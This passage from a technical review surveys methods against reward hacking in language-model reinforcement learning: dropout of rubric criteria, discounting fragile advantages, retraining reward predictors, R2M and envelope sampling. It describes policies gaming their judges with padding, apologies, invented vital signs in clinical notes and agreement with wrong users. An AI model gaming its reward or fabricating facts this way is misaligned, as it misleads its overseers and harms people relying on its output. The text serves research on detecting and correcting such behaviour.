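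If two criteria cover the same thing, removing one doesn't help because the other still rewards the shortcut. With 50 per cent dropout, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain reported for the 4B medical setting comes from the later pair of runs, and in the earlier pair the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower.

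Dropout is also unlikely to help when a single trick convinces the judge that a response meets every criterion, because that response will also get full marks on any subset of the criteria.

### Discounting fragile advantages

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the influence of responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. Their reward model ends in a linear layer, r̂ = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations for a response. If h̄ is the group's average vector and the advantage is the score minus the group's mean, then

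A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

Changing w by a vector of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

and the method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Take two responses with an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 1 from the group's average vector and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so the first advantage shrinks to 0.4 and the second becomes −0.5. The method thus reverses the least reliable advantages. In each batch, it sets ε so that a chosen share of responses falls into this group.

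Ono and colleagues trained reward models on a reference model's labels and used the reference model to compare each policy's responses with human-written ones. The table gives the policies' win rates in per cent. Ordinary training is a version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The last column shows the best of three other remedies, one of which combines several reward models.

| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | With fragile advantages discounted | Best other remedy |
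|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general requests | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general requests | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

The method helped most where ordinary training did badly. This included general requests, on which ordinary training made both policies worse. On summaries, the method made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B and gave Qwen2.5 3B a small gain. It adds almost no computing time. However, Ono and colleagues used the reference model's win rate to choose the settings for every method, so a developer would need some trusted labels to do the same.

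For the Pythia 1B policy, stopping ordinary training at its peak reference score would have given a lower score than the new method had at the end of training. That peak came at a KL divergence of about 100. Both methods still needed a KL penalty, since they collapsed when it was very weak. But a KL limit of 100 would not prevent the failure in the rare-output example, where making 96 per cent of outputs bad takes a divergence of only about 6.4.

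An advantage's sign can be hard to flip and still be wrong. Suppose a group from that example contains one bad output and seven good ones with identical activations. The bad output has an advantage of +0.875 and the others have −0.125. Its distance from the average vector is also seven times theirs, so Δ is the same for all eight. The method can therefore shrink or reverse the whole group's advantages, but it can't single out the bad output. Whether it reverses them depends on how fragile the advantages in the rest of the batch are.

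### Telling inherited errors from added ones

These experiments differ in which errors they can detect.

| Experiment | Errors added by the predictor | Errors inherited from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Ono and colleagues | Measured by the reference model | Excluded, because the reference model counts as the truth |
| Liu and colleagues | Measured by the expensive evaluator | Found by reading the outputs |
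| Known bias added to a judge | Simulated by the bonus | Not measured, because the ordinary judge's own errors stay hidden |
| Yang and colleagues | Not isolated, because GPT-4o mini had not learned from Claude's labels | Not isolated, and errors shared by both judges stay hidden |
| Regrading of rubric claims | None, because Qwen3-32B marked the rubrics itself | Shows errors that a predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's marks could inherit |

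Only Liu and colleagues' experiment shows both kinds of error in one system. Yang and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret, because Claude could have become less accurate as the policy's style changed. A constant bias in either judge, by contrast, can't explain why one score rises while the other falls. Yang and colleagues support their reading by noting that GPT-4o mini's errors almost all favoured the policy and that late responses relied on templates with little content.

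To tell whether an error comes from the predictor or the evaluator, a developer needs to have the same responses from late in training scored by the predictor, the evaluator and an independent source, such as a person. If only the predictor's score is high, the predictor added the error, and new labels from the evaluator can correct it. The frozen critic's length bias, which the answer key exposed, was this kind of error. If the evaluator's score is also high but the independent score is low, more labels from that evaluator would only reinforce the error.

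Human reviewers can check a small sample of responses, because training makes the exploited error common. In the rare-output example, 1,000 responses from the starting policy could easily contain no bad output. At β = 5, 12.9 per cent of outputs are bad, so a reviewer who reads 20 responses has a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad output.

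## Correcting the predictor with new labels

Random checks can correct individual rewards, but they leave the predictor unchanged, so it repeats its mistakes at the next step. Training the predictor on new labels from the evaluator it approximates corrects its later scores too.

### How a predictor goes out of date

A predictor learns from responses that one version of the policy wrote. Suppose these are stories of 600 to 1,000 words, and the longer ones tend to be better. The predictor learns to reward length, so the policy learns to write longer stories, and at 1,500 words the extra length is mostly padding. Length still predicts quality among the original stories, but the policy no longer writes stories like them. Researchers call this distribution shift. Reinforcement learning makes it worse than usual because the policy moves towards whatever the predictor overrates.

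Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared predictors saved after successive rounds of retraining. On responses from policies close to the starting one, all the predictors agreed with the expensive evaluator about equally well. On responses from policies trained for several hundred steps, the later predictors agreed with it better. Ye and Benton also used each predictor to train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round predictors produced policies as good as one trained on the evaluator's own scores, but the first-round predictor, which was trained only on the starting policy's responses, did not. The later predictors were also trained on more labels in total, but this gave them no clear advantage on the early policies' responses, so their improvement probably came from training on newer responses.

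### Retraining on the latest policy's responses

Ye and Benton ran two experiments in which a strong language model took the place of a human expert. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. The grading model wrote a detailed critique of each response, then scored the response from 0 to 100.

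Ye and Benton call their predictor a proxy. It started as a copy of the model it would help to train, and they fine-tuned it on the expert's critiques and scores so that it learned to write a similar critique before giving its own score. Every few hundred steps, they paused training, had the expert grade responses from the latest policy, fine-tuned the predictor on the graded responses and resumed training.

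Training directly on the expert's scores raised story quality by 39 points. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

| How the predictor learned to grade stories | Expert grades used for training or selection | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | none | 8% |
| A rubric based on the expert's critiques | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, small batches | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | about 80% |
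| Fine-tuning, medium batches | 9,000, then 4,500 per round | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning, large batches | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |

The first row still required some expert grades, because Ye and Benton used them to find the point where quality began to fall. They report that the rubric method used one-fiftieth as many grades as direct training, which implies that direct training used about 150,000. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning with small batches used about 7,500. If a human editor spent ten minutes on each story, 7,500 grades would take 1,250 hours and 150,000 would take 25,000 hours.

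The rubric method stalled after its first update. Each rubric drew on only ten graded examples, and most of the 3,000 grades were used to choose between rubrics and check for decline. Ye and Benton tried selecting examples at random, selecting those on which the predictor's repeated grades varied most, and selecting those on which it disagreed most with the expert. None of these rules produced a better predictor than the others. All three chose from about 100 responses by the current policy, so they could only find errors that appeared in those responses.

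For experiment plans, fine-tuning the predictor recovered the whole 18-point gain with up to ten times fewer expert grades than direct training. The smaller setting used 3,000 grades at first and 1,500 in each later round. A predictor given only the expert's instructions recovered 39 per cent of the gain, slightly more than the 35 per cent recovered with rubrics. Later rounds of fine-tuning often did little to improve the predictor's agreement with the expert, so most of the benefit may have come from the initial batch of grades.

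Correcting the predictor this way saves labels but still takes a lot of compute, because a predictor as large as the policy has to write a critique of every rollout. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the same expert supplied the labels and judged the results. GPT-4o likewise did both for Xie and colleagues' probe.

### What written feedback adds

Ye and Benton also trained a predictor that output only a score, using as many graded stories as in the large-batch setting. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the predictor's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

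Unlike the successful predictors, this one wasn't trained on the critiques and didn't write one before scoring. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reason before scoring were harder for a policy to exploit in ways that the evaluator could detect, so the second difference may matter as much as the first.

The predictor can also learn from an expert's critiques without the scores. In another experiment, Ye and Benton gave it the expert's critique of a story, but not the score, and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the predictor to produce the rest without seeing it. This recovered about 80 per cent of the gain, the same as training on a similar number of expert gradings with both full critiques and scores. A human expert might therefore only need to explain what is good or bad about a response, without scoring it.

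### Updating a small part at every step

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a method called R2M that updates the reward model after every policy update without any new human labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy learns. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and R2M saves the activations from its last layer for every token.
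2. The reward model reads each response and summarises it in one vector.
3. A cross-attention layer uses this vector to pick out relevant information from the policy's activations and combines it into a second vector.
4. A scoring head turns a mixture of the two vectors into a reward. The second vector's share grows during training.
5. After the policy update, R2M scores the group again with the new activations. It treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and updates the cross-attention layer and the scoring head with a Bradley–Terry loss.

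The rest of the reward model stays frozen. SWIFT also reads a policy's activations but has no such update.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO and GRPO. The table gives the RLOO results in per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show how often a model judge preferred the policy's answers over a fixed set of answers, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
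|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 15.5 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 28.4 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Trained further beforehand, then fixed | 30.5 | 22.8 | 67.3 |
| Only the scoring head updated | 31.0 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

The activations help only if R2M keeps learning how to use them. Without updates, the Llama policy scored 24.4 per cent, about the same as the 25.4 per cent it reached when random noise replaced the activations.

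Huang and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible. The policy already computes the activations, and the cross-attention layer for the Llama policy and its 8-billion-parameter reward model has about 34 million weights, 0.4 per cent of the reward model's size. Moving the activations between machines could add more overhead, since a 500-token response from Llama 3 8B has about two million activation values. Huang and colleagues suggest placing a copy of the cross-attention layer next to the policy, so that only one vector per response is sent in each direction.

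The lack of new labels is also R2M's main weakness. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. If an apology gets the highest score in its group, R2M treats it as the preferred response and raises its score further. The policy's activations may change the ranking, but R2M receives no outside label marking the apology as bad.

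R2M became more accurate on stored UltraFeedback pairs, rising from 69.2 to 78.6 per cent in the Llama run, compared with 72.3 per cent for the original reward model. This doesn't show that it stays accurate on what the policy writes late in training. R2M also gave the policy higher rewards than the fixed model did, but a reward model's own scores can't show that it has avoided reward hacking. The AlpacaEval results are better evidence because they come from a separate judge.

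A second term in the loss is meant to spread out the rewards within a group when the responses become similar. It standardises the scores, turns them into probabilities and lowers the entropy of those probabilities. As written, the formula can't reward widening all the gaps by the same factor, because scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same standardised values as 10, 20, 30 and 40. It favours groups in which one response stands out from the rest. Removing the term lowered the Llama score from 34.5 to 32.3 per cent, so the term may help for a different reason from the one Huang and colleagues give.

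### Choosing labels before the main training run

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a method that aims to find the predictor's harmful errors before the final policy is trained. It chooses which responses an expert should label. The developer uses the labels to correct the predictor, then trains the policy on the corrected predictor.

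Let h be the true reward, j the original judge's score and r the corrected judge's score. Let ρ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. Regret is the difference in quality between a policy trained on h and one trained on r, after subtracting the KL penalty from each. Assuming that training reaches the exponential tilt described in the previous section, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

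regret ≤ (β/2) · coverage · Var_ρ(h − r)

The variance measures the error remaining in the corrected judge, apart from any constant offset. Coverage is the largest factor by which any policy trained on r, on h or on a weighted average of the two could produce a response more often than ρ does.

In the rare-output example at β = 10, training raised the share of bad outputs from 0.1 to 95.7 per cent. If the developer draws labels from the starting policy, the variance of the error is only 0.004, but coverage is 0.957/0.001, or 957. The bound on regret is then 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19, well above the actual regret of 1.6.

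If half of the labelled responses were bad outputs, coverage would fall to 2 and the variance would rise to 1. The judge would be no better, but the first few labels would reveal its mistake, which could easily go unnoticed with labels from the starting policy.

### How the envelope finds unlikely responses

The developer can't calculate coverage directly because h is unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward within a certain distance of the judge. For each response, they find the highest probability that any policy trained on one of these rewards could give it. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution. A theorem that Shtarkov published in 1987 implies that no other distribution has smaller worst-case coverage.

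Two limits define how far a reward can be from the judge. M limits the standard deviation of the difference on responses from the judge-trained policy, meaning a policy trained on the uncorrected judge. S limits the gap between the largest and smallest differences. If that policy writes a response with probability s, and S is the limit that matters, the response's value before rescaling is

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−βS))

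The developer samples from the envelope by rejection sampling, drawing responses from the judge-trained policy and accepting each with probability e^(−βS) times this value divided by s. The next table gives an example with three possible responses and e^(−βS) = 0.01.

| Probability under the judge-trained policy | Value before rescaling | Chance of acceptance | Probability in the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
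| 90% | 0.999 | 1.1% | 41% |
| 9% | 0.908 | 10% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.503 | 50% | 21% |

The envelope therefore favours responses that the judge-trained policy writes less often. In this example, the developer needs about 41 draws for each accepted response. The number can be far higher, and two of Dandapanthula and colleagues' small simulations would have needed 240,000 and 13 million draws. Their alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for unlikely responses, which worked in small simulations. They acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated a scalable version for language models.

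They also prove a result for a simple case where a share ε of the starting policy's outputs is bad, divided evenly among K different outputs. Finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels when sampling from the starting policy, and on the order of K log K when sampling from the envelope. No other distribution can do better than the envelope. The proof assumes that each label corrects the judge's score for that output only. The envelope also can't distinguish harmful rare responses from harmless ones before an expert labels them. In simulations with varying errors, it needed 16 labels to remove over 90 per cent of the regret with five possible outputs, and 64 with 17. Language has vastly more harmless rare outputs than that, so the method depends on each label also improving the judge's scores for similar responses.

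### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored how complete they were. The judge's rubric gave credit for recorded vital signs, even invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and other precise values. The judge scored the note 18 out of 18.

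GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, labelled eight notes in place of a physician. The notes came either from the untrained model or from the envelope. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO on the corrected judge's preferences. The table shows averages over three runs after 128 updates.

| Measure | Untrained model | Labels from the untrained model | Labels from the envelope |
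|---|---|---|---|
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with at least three invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095 (95 per cent interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels prevented the damage, but the resulting policy was hardly better than the untrained model. The difference also varied between training runs. When the researchers kept one set of labelled notes and rubrics fixed and repeated the 64-update training with two other random seeds, the differences were 0.011 and 0.070.

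In one run, the rubric based on ordinary labels also included the point that "vitals normal" does not justify inventing individual values. But rubrics based on ordinary labels only reduced or capped the score for invented values, while those based on envelope labels gave the lowest possible score. This difference in strictness may explain much of the result.

The clinical test is also weak evidence for the envelope's weighting. The researchers set S so that the sampler would accept about 80 per cent of notes from the judge-trained policy. At that rate, rejection can raise a note's share by at most a quarter, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. They found that labelling the judge-trained policy's notes without rejection also worked in this test. The weighting did matter in simulations where the judge overrated several rare outputs by different amounts.

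The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only the correct answer or the user's. The researchers calculated the trained policy from the tilt formula instead of training one. The model originally chose the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. With a judge that rewarded agreement, this rose to 37.7 per cent.

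After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1 per cent when the answers were drawn from the envelope and still above 33 per cent when they were drawn from the original model. Labelling every answer to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. But with only two answers per question, a developer could label all 116 answers directly. The experiment illustrates the theory well, but it doesn't show that the method can find errors among the countless responses a model could write to an open question.

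### How close the judge must be

The theorem about the envelope requires the true reward and the corrected judge's scores to lie within the chosen distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this typically can't be verified. In the clinical experiment, however, it always holds because all scores lie between 0 and 1. The difference between any two rewards therefore lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1 and its range can't exceed 2. Both are within the limits the researchers set, with M equal to 1 and S at least 2.

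These limits are so wide that the guarantee has no practical use in this experiment. With β = 10, S of at least 2 and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, the bound multiplies the remaining error by at least 1.9 billion, while regret can't exceed 2 when the scores lie between 0 and 1. Support for the method therefore comes from the measured results.

Narrower limits give a tighter bound but can exclude the true reward. Suppose the starting policy writes an excellent response 1 per cent of the time. This response has a true reward of 1, but the judge scores it −1. For all other responses, the true reward and the judge's score are both 0. At β = 10, a policy trained on the judge almost never writes the excellent response.

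| Where the labels come from | Share that are the excellent response | Draws per labelled response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Envelope with S = 0.5 | 1 in 15,000 | about 150 |
| Envelope with S = 2 | 1 in 2 | about 240 million |

With S = 0.5, the true reward lies outside the limits and the envelope almost never reveals the error. With S = 2, it would reveal the error at once, but rejection sampling is impractical. The starting policy is the best source of responses to label here. A developer who doesn't know whether the judge overrates bad responses or underrates good ones could split the labels between responses from the starting policy and responses from the judge-trained policy.

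### Labels and compute compared

| Correction | New labels in the experiments | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining between rounds | 3,000 to 20,000 at first, then half as many per round | Repeated fine-tuning, and a critique of every rollout |
| R2M | none | Updating a small part of the reward model at every step |
| Envelope sampling, clinical notes | 8 | A preliminary training run on the uncorrected judge |

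The eight clinical labels were enough because a strong model could infer a general rule from a single example of an invented blood pressure. This works only for judges that follow written instructions. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned their story predictor on a small number of labels, its agreement with the expert got worse before it improved, so they started with thousands. Their rubric method was cheaper but recovered only about a third of the possible gain.

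R2M needs little enough compute to run all the time, but it can't replace labels when the reward model scores the wrong response higher. Retraining has the strongest evidence of large improvements over a long run. Envelope sampling is better suited to finding a serious error before the main run, especially when experts can label only a few responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds of their method to future work.

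### Detecting drift from a small stream of labels

The simplest check is to have the evaluator grade a sample of the policy's latest responses. In their rubric experiments, Ye and Benton did this with 100 responses every 50 steps. They updated the predictor if the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, and otherwise continued training. In the story experiments, the policy wrote 3,200 responses in 50 steps, so these checks covered about 3 per cent of them. The grades can also help train the next predictor. A developer should save the policy at each check, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

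A second measure, the correlation between the predictor's advantages and the evaluator's, shows whether the predictor still ranks responses correctly. It is calculated within each prompt and averaged across prompts. Suppose the evaluator gives four responses to a prompt scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the predictor gives them 60, 50, 70 and 80. Subtracting the mean from each set of scores gives advantages of −15, −5, 5 and 15 for the evaluator and −5, −15, 5 and 15 for the predictor, so the correlation is 0.8.

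Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 graded responses to measure this correlation cleanly, with 16 responses to each of 50 or 60 prompts. A developer who collects 100 grades per check would need about ten checks to gather that many, and by then some of the grades would be for responses from an older policy. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing between similar predictors, or for deciding whether a retrained one is ready, than for detecting a problem quickly.

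A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee that training is still helping. In some later rounds, the evaluator's scores fell even though the correlation was positive. Ye and Benton tried to predict the change in the evaluator's score from the policy gradient, but their estimates were nearly always positive, even when the score was falling. They suggest that problems such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can cause sudden collapses that a calculation based on small changes misses.

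The clinical experiment shows why one early check isn't enough. With labels from the untrained model, quality after 32 updates was 0.663, slightly above its starting value, and only 0.5 per cent of notes had three or more invented vital signs. By 64 updates, quality had fallen to 0.589 and 15.1 per cent of notes had that many. The original judge's completeness score rose throughout. The count of invented vital signs was a much clearer signal than average quality, but developers can count a type of error only after someone has noticed it.
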